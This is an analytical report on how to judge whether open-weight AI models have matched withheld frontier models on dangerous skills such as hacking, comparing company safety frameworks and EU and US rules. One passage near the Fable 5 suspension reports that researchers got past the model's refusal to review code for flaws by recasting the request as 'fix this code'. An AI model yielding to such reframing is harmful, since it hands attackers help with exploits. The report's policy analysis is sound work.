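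One of them is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. It comes after pretraining, and developers rarely publish how much compute they use for it. MIRI leaves it out of its figures, assuming it used less than 10% of the pretraining compute for the great majority of models up to September 2025. That may have been reasonable for those models, but not for one whose developer concentrates on this stage.

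Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, is harder to account for. A student model needs much less compute than its teacher, and the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. By that count its efficiency factor would be over 30, although its developers had not found a way to build the teacher with less compute. Ho notes that distillation helps a smaller company reach a level that someone else has already reached, but not exceed it.

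The compute that distillation saves also varies by skill. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train one with 7 billion parameters, compared with the 37 billion that R1 uses at a time. The smaller model scored 93% on a standard set of maths problems, close to R1's 97%, but 56% on a harder maths competition, where R1 scored 80%. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and considerably more for a narrow skill. A parity decision usually concerns a narrow skill, although safeguards like Fable's limit how much of that skill a student model can learn.

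Specialised data creates a similar problem. Ho now thinks that much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better data, aimed at the tasks developers want models to do well. If so, an efficiency factor estimated from maths and coding benchmarks may be wrong for biology. Filtering biology material out of the training data would also barely change the compute.

Models can also use extra compute at run time, by reasoning for longer before they answer. MIRI scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so part of the improvement it attributed to training came from using more compute for each answer. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* treats this as a minor problem because dangerous tasks usually cost little to run, and cites a study in which a successful exploit cost about $24. Shah replied that costs matter for the hardest tasks models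 can currently do. The long attacks on AISI's cyber ranges support his point, since a single run can cost hundreds of dollars.

Finally, training compute figures are often missing. Epoch's May table lacks them for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, most other closed models of 2026 and some of the newest open ones. A withheld model's developer knows its own figure, but the public would have to trust its comparison unless an outside auditor checked the records.

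### More ability from the same base model

Comparing models by pretraining compute alone can miss gains from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. In the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", so the two models have the same pretraining compute.

They are far apart in ability. The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of difficult command-line work, and from 19.4 to 42.5 on SWE-Marathon, which tests long coding tasks. It rose less on HLE, a set of expert-level questions, from 54.7 to 62.5. Hacking scores also rose sharply, more than doubling on ExploitBench. These are Z.ai's own figures, but Anthropic's and CAISI's tests also found GLM-5.3 well ahead of earlier open models at hacking.

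Adjusting effective compute for release date hardly helps. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, two months of progress gives an efficiency factor of 1.2, and if it improves 60-fold a year, the factor is about 2. Neither factor would have predicted how much better the model became at building exploits. No single factor could describe gains that ranged from a few points on one test to a sixfold increase on another.

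SiliconANGLE reports that, for the further training, Z.ai put the model in simulated developer workstations and gave it complex programming tasks, some of which took days. AI agents built the workstations, modelling them on real software projects. According to Constellation Research, Z.ai wanted the tasks to look "more like real units of expert work". Z.ai's model card does not include the amount of compute used for this training.

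Z.ai called the model's hacking ability "emergent" and wrote that it developed faster than expected as the company increased post-training. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws, using practice cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts may be true, since practice at finding flaws and general programming skill could together have made the model better at exploiting them. If the ability was mostly a by-product, other open developers could produce it unintentionally by training harder on ordinary software work.

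### Choosing which models to test

Compute estimates are still useful for deciding which open models need a proper test. Lawmakers already use compute thresholds similarly, to pick out models that need closer scrutiny. As with a trigger based on a general index, a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, so evaluators should assume a high efficiency factor.

The factor they choose still makes a large difference. If a withheld model was trained with 5e26 operations, then a year later a factor of 50, the top of Ho's range, would mean testing every open model trained with at least 1e25 operations. None of the leading open models with a compute figure in Epoch's May table used that much. A factor of 200, the top of MIRI's range, would lower the threshold to 2.5e24, and nearly all of those models would qualify for testing. Evaluators with limited staff could instead start with the largest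 open training runs and work down the list.

Compute estimates also let evaluators prepare before there is an open model to test. In the worked example, a company training with 5e25 operations could match the withheld model after 7 to 25 months, so an evaluator who needs half a year to write new hacking tasks should start immediately. The estimates may also expose inflated benchmark scores. If an open model trained with a hundredth of the withheld model's compute ties with it on a public benchmark, evaluators should check for distillation and tuning to the test before trusting the score.

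An open model with low effective compute still needs testing, because distillation and post-training may have given it one dangerous skill with little compute. Evaluators would have tested GLM-5.3 only if their rules covered further training of an existing model as well as new pretraining runs. In addition to the trigger based on a general index, a workable rule would have evaluators test an open model if its effective compute is high or if its developer has put it through extensive further training in programming, hacking or biology.

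## Rules that already compare one model with others

Several AI companies' safety policies include comparisons with rival models, and EU and US government rules on AI and exports include similar ones. Somebody designing a parity test can check what each rule compares, what evidence it accepts, who decides, and what the decision changes. Most of these rules were written for other purposes, and none can serve as a parity test as it stands.

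### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy on AI abilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It defines two levels of danger, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI must have strong safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

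Under one clause, if another leading developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its own safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support its claim that they are.

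The rival's model only has to reach a level of danger, which is a much looser requirement than matching OpenAI's model. The levels are broad, so one High model can be far better at hacking than another. The wording also doesn't require the two models to be at the same level. If OpenAI judged the open model GLM-5.3 to be High in cybersecurity, a literal reading could allow OpenAI to relax the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which it rates as Critical. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, because attackers would gain abilities that GLM-5.3 doesn't have. But that condition would then be the only check on whether the models are comparable, and OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk or name any test for one.

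OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival means little when the rival's weights are public. Anyone can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, so almost any safeguard on a closed model would be stronger. The promise is more useful when the rival is another closed developer, whose safeguards OpenAI could compare with its own.

Rival models can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the competitor clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews each release of a model that has crossed a threshold. It considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. Only the competitor clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment, so a rival's release could make the panel more relaxed about a launch without the public hearing of it. The panel makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides,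 and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's framework gives detailed instructions for testing the company's own models. Testers should use the strongest settings and the best available harness on a version that almost never refuses, and should fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. OpenAI then treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. The framework gives no such instructions for testing the competitor's model, although the clause depends on what that model can do.

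The thresholds themselves are harder to weaken. A model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021, so a powerful open model released in 2026 doesn't change the comparison. OpenAI can't cite an equally helpful open model to argue that its next model is below High. It can only argue that a High model needs fewer safeguards, and it must do so publicly if it uses the clause.

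The text may change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra as Critical and linked to its April 2025 announcement of the current version. The posts listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November include no new edition, so the 2025 clause seems to be the latest one published. In May 2026 OpenAI issued a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, but it called the older document the foundation of its approach.

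### Anthropic's lead over its competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Version 3 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace of AI development and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change.

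The current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its appendix on competitors applies mainly to "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress. The commitments depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
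| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed those competitors' reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
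| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The standard of evidence in the first row works against caution. Anthropic must delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead, and it can stop delaying as soon as it no longer believes the lead is significant. If Anthropic thought it was 60% likely to be far ahead, it would hardly have clear evidence, so the commitment wouldn't apply. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that a gap exists until the data rule it out.

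Anthropic doesn't define a "significant" lead either. Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag on hacking ran from about four to seven months, and any of these could be judged significant or not. A lead in general ability could also differ from a lead in AI research. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. That information is hard to get because the commitment also depends on models that competitors haven't released yet.

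A highly capable open-weight model would probably end both of Anthropic's commitments to delay. The first applies only while Anthropic is the only company with such a model. The second requires every relevant competitor to have a strong case for safety, which a developer that has published its weights would probably struggle to make because it can't stop others from modifying them. The open model would only need to cross the same threshold as Anthropic's, even if it was less capable. Anthropic says it may still pause in cases the appendix doesn't cover, and would strongly consider doing so, but that would be at its discretion.

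Anthropic has stricter procedures for using marginal risk as a justification. If it concludes that the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other companies' models, it must say so in its Risk Report, a safety assessment it publishes every three to six months. The report must compare the abilities and safeguards of Anthropic's models with those of competitors' models, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

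Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if its marginal contribution is small. It guarantees outside review of the reasoning only when the Trust asks for it or when a report on highly capable models has significant redactions. It asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, so their comments may come after the company has acted.

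These are better protections than OpenAI's, at least on paper, because people other than the executives who want to release the model have to agree. But they may not apply to the Mythos restrictions. The policy's four capability thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, AI systems that might sabotage their surroundings, and automated research, but not hacking. Anthropic could decide that open models had caught up with Mythos Preview at exploiting software, and make Mythos Preview available to everyone, without reaching any of these thresholds. It would have to update its published analysis if the newly available model were significantly more capable in the covered areas, and it could discuss hacking in a Risk Report.

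As with OpenAI, one of Anthropic's thresholds has a fixed baseline, which later open models don't raise. For new biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can substitute for rare experts whom a team would have to recruit if the best AI models available were those of 2023.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines dangerous levels of ability and recommends protections for each. In the February 2025 version, the company noted that the protections would work for society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on whether they did. This condition is much looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't specify a rival model, a standard of proof or a duty to announce a change. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced a third version in September 2025, which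 added areas of risk and refined the company's risk assessment.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 defined its risk levels by marginal risk. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" somebody to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios, and Meta would then stop development. A model that gave significant help but didn't make the scenario possible was high risk, and Meta would not release it. The scenarios also had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could already bring them about with existing tools. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track include the same requirement, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly inspired those criteria.

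Meta's wording includes the word "uniquely", so if an open model already enables a certain attack, a second model that enables it could avoid the critical label altogether, however dangerous it is. Under OpenAI's framework, the second model would still be High, and the company would have to justify weaker safeguards. Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights, so its own earlier releases could have become part of the baseline for its later ones.

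### "Similarly safe or safer" models in Europe

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that companies sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories can follow a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the reference model must already have been shown to comply with the Code, and the comparison is based on benchmark scores and other characteristics, such as architecture.

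Under the Code's text, the newer model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, allowing for a negligible margin of error. The provider must also not foresee any materially different way for the newer model to cause the harm in question, or know of differences in architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would be likely to increase the risk.

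Requiring the newer model to score no higher than the older one on every benchmark makes it difficult to hide one dangerous skill behind a good average. How difficult depends on the benchmarks and on what "negligible" means. If the two models are equally capable and the provider runs ten independent benchmarks, the newer model would pass about once in 1,000 tries. If the provider lets it score up to one standard error higher on each benchmark, the chance of passing is 18%, or 60% with only three benchmarks. A provider can therefore improve the odds of passing by running fewer tests, and a stronger model could pass if the benchmarks were saturated.

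The provider also has to know a lot about the reference model. According to the Code, companies normally have this information only about their own models and possibly open ones. In practice, the provision mostly helps companies with a family of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

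A signatory normally has to let independent experts evaluate a model, unless the model qualifies for an exemption. It also doesn't need to publish summaries of its safety framework and report for a qualifying model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A company's own judgement that two models are similar can therefore exempt it from an independent evaluation that might have found otherwise.

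A developer couldn't easily use this provision to release a withheld model, because the developer would have to treat the open model as the reference and show that its own model was no more capable. Mythos Preview would struggle to pass because of its small lead over GLM-5.3, even if that lead is noise. The open model would also have to be safe, so the developer couldn't rely on the marginal-risk argument.

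The Code's security rules come close to that argument. Signatories must protect a model's weights from theft unless its abilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is sound, since a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. The test is also cautious, because a model that only equals the open one isn't exempt. But this exemption has no list of benchmarks like the one for similarly safe models, and a closed model could be worse than an open one in general and still be better at building exploits. The open model also doesn't have to be safe for the exemption to apply.

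### Training compute in the AI Diffusion rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned exports of AI chips, but it brought model weights under US export control for the first time. American companies would have needed a licence to send most countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than 1e26 operations. This requirement did not cover access to a model over the internet, because the user never receives the weights.

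The rule did not cover models whose weights were already published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the strongest open-weight model, even if they were above the 1e26 threshold. It was therefore designed to exempt more closed models as open models improved, without an official having to decide each time that a particular closed model had become harmless. Of these rules, it is the closest to an automatic parity rule.

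Like any comparison of raw compute, the rule's threshold of 1e26 operations doesn't account for better methods, so an open model could be very strong at hacking without coming near it. If officials had also used operations to decide which open model was the most powerful, a large but wasteful open training run could have freed better closed models from the rule. That comparison would also have missed most gains from post-training, like GLM-5.3's.

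If officials had used performance instead, they would have needed to choose tests, a margin and a way of combining different skills.

This was never tried in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying the rule was bureaucratic and would hold back American innovation.

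### Foreign availability

American export law already had a test for a similar problem. Exporters complained that controls were pointless when a customer could buy the same product from another country. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, they could ask the Commerce Department to find that a controlled product had "foreign availability". Congress has since replaced the Act, but the regulations written under it remain the most carefully worked-out version of this test.

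The department had to establish that:

- the product was available in fact to the country in question from a source outside the United States;
- there was enough of it to make the American control ineffective;
- its quality was comparable to that of the American product.

To judge quality, officials compared products on function, technological approach, performance, ease of maintenance, lifespan, and any other attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. For a country targeted by the controls, "enough" meant enough to meet its military needs, so that American sales would add nothing significant. Exporters had to support their claims with reasonable evidence, and the department consulted other agencies before deciding.

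In July 1989 the Commerce Secretary, Robert Mosbacher, used the test to lift controls on a class of desktop personal computers for buyers in the Soviet bloc, after his department found that comparable machines were widely available from other countries. The Defense Department objected. The dispute was over what a hostile buyer could actually obtain, which depended on the computer market of the 1980s as much as on the machines.

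Availability and quantity are usually easy to establish for open-weight models. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 and make as many copies as they want. An attacker still needs hardware to run it, so a strict official might ask whether the target country or group has enough chips. The test as written also counts only foreign sources. GLM-5.3 would qualify because its developer is Chinese, but an equally dangerous open model from OpenAI or Reflection AI would not, although attackers could download it just as easily.

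Comparable quality is the hard part to judge. The last item on the list is the most useful because it ties the comparison to the reason for the control. For Mythos Preview, that would mean mainly comparing the ability to build exploits, and general knowledge scores would count for little. "Technological approach" would be a bad criterion for AI, since an attacker doesn't care whether a model learned its skills by distillation or from scratch. The regulations also set no numerical limit on how much worse a product can be and still count as comparable.

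A finding of foreign availability normally led the government to drop the control or approve the licence. If dropping the control would harm national security, the president could keep it in place for up to 18 months while diplomats tried to persuade the other country to stop selling. Diplomats can't recall published weights, so for AI the delay would be useful mainly for giving defenders time to repair their systems. The 1979 law was not written for that purpose.

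### The rules side by side

| Rule | What it compares | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival's danger level and safeguards with OpenAI's own | "Rigorous" confirmation, with no named tests | OpenAI's leadership, with board oversight | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards and must announce it |
| Anthropic, competitor appendix | Whether rivals have, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and how safe it is | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | Anthropic | Whether Anthropic must delay |
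| Anthropic, marginal risk | Its abilities and safeguards with competitors' | Analysis in a Risk Report | Chief executive and scaling officer, plus the board and Trust if it plays a major role | Anthropic may go ahead despite high industry-wide risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether others adopt similar protections | None named | Google | Its own adoption may depend on theirs |
| Meta, 2025 | What a model enables beyond existing tools | Threat scenarios and tests of the model | Meta | Stop development, withhold, or release |
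| EU, similarly safe models | A model with one that already complies | All benchmark scores, plus architecture and other traits | The provider, subject to the EU's AI Office | No outside evaluation or published summary |
| EU, weight security | A model with the best downloadable ones | Not specified | The provider, subject to the AI Office | No duty to protect the weights |
| AI Diffusion rule (abandoned) | A closed model with 1e26 operations and the strongest open model | Mainly training compute | US Commerce Department | Whether exporting the weights needs a licence |
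| Foreign availability | An American product with foreign ones | Availability, quantity and comparable quality | Commerce Department, with a presidential override | The control ends or the licence goes through |

None of these rules sets a numerical parity margin for dangerous skills or the confidence needed to declare a match. The EU's "negligible" margin comes closest, but two providers could apply it differently and both claim to have followed it.

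The rules also don't specify how much effort testers should put into each model. They set no common budget in tokens or dollars, and they don't settle whether the open model should be fine-tuned first. None of them requires task-by-task results for both models, which a paired test needs, or a second test on fresh tasks after a first pass.

Finally, the comparisons are the same whether a developer wants to let more customers use a monitored model or publish its weights. OpenAI's instructions call for fine-tuning when it plans to release weights, but its competitor clause has the same conditions for both. A finding that justifies wider access could therefore also support publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

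## Why a developer may declare parity too early

Existing rules mostly let the developer of a withheld model judge whether open models have caught up, and the developer often stands to make a lot of money if it decides they have. Even an honest developer can get this wrong, because people tend to stop checking once they have a result that benefits them.

### Who gains and who pays

While a developer withholds a model, customers who want more than its public models offer can move to an open-weight model that costs far less to run, and some won't return. Declaring parity lets the developer start selling the model to everyone. If the declaration is wrong, the harm comes later, mostly to the victims of attacks, who had no say in the decision. The developer might pay damages or lose customers, but investigators can rarely trace a break-in to a particular model.

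Some invented figures show how far this can bend a decision. Waiting for a proper test would cost the developer $60 million in sales. A mistaken release would let attackers do $2 billion of damage, and the developer would eventually bear 5% of that, or $100 million. Waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is higher than:

break-even chance = cost of waiting / cost of a mistake

The developer's break-even chance of a mistake is 60 / 100, or 60%. For society as a whole, the cost of waiting should also include what customers lose, say another $140 million, and a mistake costs the full $2 billion, so the break-even chance is 200 / 2,000, or 10%. If the chance of a mistake is 30%, releasing the model is a good bet for the developer but a bad one for society as a whole.

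Developers do sometimes resist this pressure. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, covers remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said the company had planned to release Mythos in February 2026 and delayed wide access by four months to strengthen its safeguards. He didn't see rivals training on Claude's answers as a serious commercial threat, and worried more that their models would inherit its dangerous abilities without the safeguards. This is his own account. No open model was close to Mythos that spring, so Anthropic probably lost fewer customers than it would with the same delay today.

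### Choosing the test, the comparator and the date

The developer can also choose which tests to run, which version of its own model to compare, and when to announce the result. The table shows invented results from six hacking tests of 100 tasks each. The withheld model's true success rate is 70% on every test, and the open model's is 60%.

| Test | Withheld model | Open model | Shortfall (points) |
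|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 57% | 15 |
| B | 69% | 61% | 8 |
| C | 74% | 57% | 17 |
| D | 67% | 62% | 5 |
| E | 68% | 70% | −2 |
| F | 71% | 60% | 11 |
| Average | 70% | 61% | 9 |

A developer that published only test E could announce that the open model had overtaken its own. The result would pass a non-inferiority test with a 10-point margin, because the upper bound on the shortfall is −2 + 1.645 × 6.5, or about 9 points. A single test would give this false pass only 5% of the time, but with six tests, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. Selective publication can happen without anyone planning it, for example if several teams each run a test and the company announces the most striking result.

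The choice of comparator can also lead a developer to declare parity too early. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI couldn't finish a hacking test on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks. Counting Claude's refusals as failures would have made the open model look stronger than it was. The developer can also choose when to run the comparison, and every new open model gives it another chance at a favourable result.

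Anthropic made a narrow parity claim in June 2026, when it was under great pressure. On 12 June the US government ordered it to stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for all customers. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Rediff's *Anthropic Slams US' Suspension of Fable 5, Mythos 5 as 'Misunderstanding'* (2026) quotes the company as calling this level of capability "widely available from other models". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* later named Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 among the models that could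 find the same flaws.

Anthropic seems to have been right on this narrow point. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the security expert Katie Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report. She wrote that Fable had refused to review the code for security problems, and that the researchers had then asked it to "fix this code". But a tie on a few easy flaws is no evidence that Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on anything harder. Anthropic used the tie only to dispute one demonstration. A developer looking for a reason to lift its restrictions could have presented it as parity.

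### What GovAI found in company policies

In the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) explicitly or implicitly compared their own risk with that of rival models. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024, and the other five companies introduced their own versions between February and April 2025.

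The researchers point out that other industries rarely measure risk this way. It is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses, and no company explained how it would make the comparison. A company would have to establish that the rival model had crossed a danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards were weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk. Companies usually lack the information for the first two judgements. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't yet tell whether its own model had crossed a threshold, so it was unlikely to be more certain about a competitor's. Rivals also keep some safeguards secret and may exaggerate what their models can do.

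This criticism is weaker when the rival model is open-weight, because anyone can download the model, test it for as long as they like, and assume that attackers will remove its safeguards. The developer still has to estimate how much fine-tuning would improve the model, and test it as thoroughly as its own models.

Having an open model's weights doesn't help a developer much in judging total risk. Williams and colleagues argue that lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 1,000 people want help with an attack. Perhaps 200 could find an open model and get it running, while 700 would ask a famous closed model they already use. Lifting the closed model's restrictions would raise the number of people with help from 200 to at least 700, even if the two models were equally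 capable. The developer's monitoring would catch some of them, so monitoring should continue after parity. Accidental harm, such as bad health advice, also grows with the number of users.

Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose an attack has two stages, and the open model succeeds at the first 90% of the time and at the second 30% of the time. The withheld model succeeds 50% and 60% of the time. If the stages are independent, the chances of completing the attack are:

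open model alone = 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

withheld model alone = 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%

each model on its better stage = 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%

The models' overall success rates are only 3 percentage points apart, but releasing the withheld model would double an attacker's chance of success. Testers can detect this added risk by scoring each stage separately or by testing the two models together.

### Small steps that add up

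Williams and colleagues describe two ways these clauses could erode safety standards even if every company made its comparisons perfectly. One careless company could lower its safeguards, and the others could quickly follow to avoid losing ground. Or many companies could each make a change that increases the risk only slightly, so that nobody notices how much the total risk has grown.

The table shows how the second process could work. The best open model scores 50% on a test of a hazardous skill. Six companies then publish models in turn, and each checks that its model is no more than 5 points better than the best one already available.

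| Release | Score | Points above the previous best | Points above the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 65% | 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 70% | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 80% | 5 | 30 |

Every company could truthfully say that its release added at most 5 points, even though the last model scores 30 points above the starting level of 50%. If the scores were the chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage attack, the chance of completing the whole attack would have risen from 0.1% to 11%. If the baseline had been fixed at 50%, only the first release would have been within the margin.

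*Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can stay under any limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by 10%. A reader objected that the risks from different developers don't simply add up, and gave a deliberately bleak example. Each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and a 10% chance of making it safe. With two developers, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4%, and a third raises it to 89.3%. The original poster agreed that adding the risks was naive. But the third developer's contribution looks small only because the first two have already made disaster likely, so the example is a poor defence of the third.

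A moving baseline is sometimes appropriate. If attackers can already download a model that scores 75%, one that scores 80% adds only 5 points to what they have. A frozen baseline shows how much danger has built up in total, and a moving one shows how much the latest release adds, so a developer should report both. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of developers' safety policies, found that they were inconsistent about which kind of baseline they used.

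In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss. They write that comparing the model with existing ones may seem sensible but is "based on a moving target", and they object that OpenAI relied on its own framework, with no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests, so the next developer had more models to cite when claiming parity.

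The criticism is fair for the comparison with open rivals, but less fair for the comparison with OpenAI's own o3, because the danger threshold behind the o3 comparison has a fixed baseline.

### Reasons to exaggerate the gap or hide it

A closed developer can also gain by claiming that open models are far behind. Customers will pay more for a model they think has no equal, and a wide gap makes restrictions look worthwhile. The same company may therefore want to stress the gap to customers and play it down to a regulator.

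Anthropic's position on open models is awkward. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter defending open-weight AI, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, objected that Anthropic had made the letter's argument on its own behalf six weeks earlier. The comparison is only partly fair, because in June Anthropic was defending a model it could monitor and switch off. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that Anthropic said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities, and calls the statement ambiguous.

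Open-weight developers have reason to advertise parity, since matching a famous restricted model is good publicity. Z.ai advertised parity for GLM-5.3, though to its credit, it included the tests on which the model was far behind. The Chinese security company 360 had made a bolder claim in June, that Tulongfeng, its system for finding flaws, was equivalent to Mythos. According to The Standard, nobody had independently verified this. Tulongfeng combines AI models with security data and automated tools, so even a correct claim would apply to the whole system and not to any one model.

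If governments began to restrict dangerous open models, these developers would instead have reason to play down their models' hazardous skills or avoid testing them. The Next Web notes that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. This doesn't mean the company was hiding anything, but evaluators should never treat missing results as low scores.

An early declaration can also be expensive for the developer. Williams and colleagues note that careful companies may attract customers and staff who value safety. They also think a company could face greater legal liability if it recognised a danger, guarded against it, and then relaxed its safeguards because a rival had, since it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. In the earlier example, suppose courts and lost business raised the developer's share of the damage from 5% to 20%, or $400 million. The developer would then gain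 by waiting whenever the chance of a mistake was above 15%, which is much closer to society's threshold of 10%. However, liability has this effect only if victims can show which model the attackers used.

### The case against waiting

If AI becomes essential to most work, the companies that control the strongest models will decide who can use them, for what, and at what price. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls this "digital feudalism". With open weights, organisations can check a model for hidden faults and adapt it to their own work. The essay argues that open models that trail the frontier are not enough, because users who needed the best tools would still have to rent them from a few companies.

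There is good evidence for this worry from June, when a single government letter led Anthropic to cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Security teams that relied on the models fell back on older Claude models or switched to GPT-5.5, according to Security Affairs. A model running on their own machines would have kept working. thezvi argued that defenders lost ground every day that Mythos was unavailable.

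Z.ai's case for wide access rests on the same worry about dependence. With GLM-5.3 it announced Open Source Shield, a programme meant to audit selected open-source projects and provide the model for defensive work. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right, and they favour giving defenders strong tools early.

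Open weights may also reduce risks from AI itself. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that open weights let researchers outside the AI companies study a model's workings and retrain it for safety experiments. It also argues that they make the public more aware of what AI can do, which could make it harder for a small group to seize power with AI.

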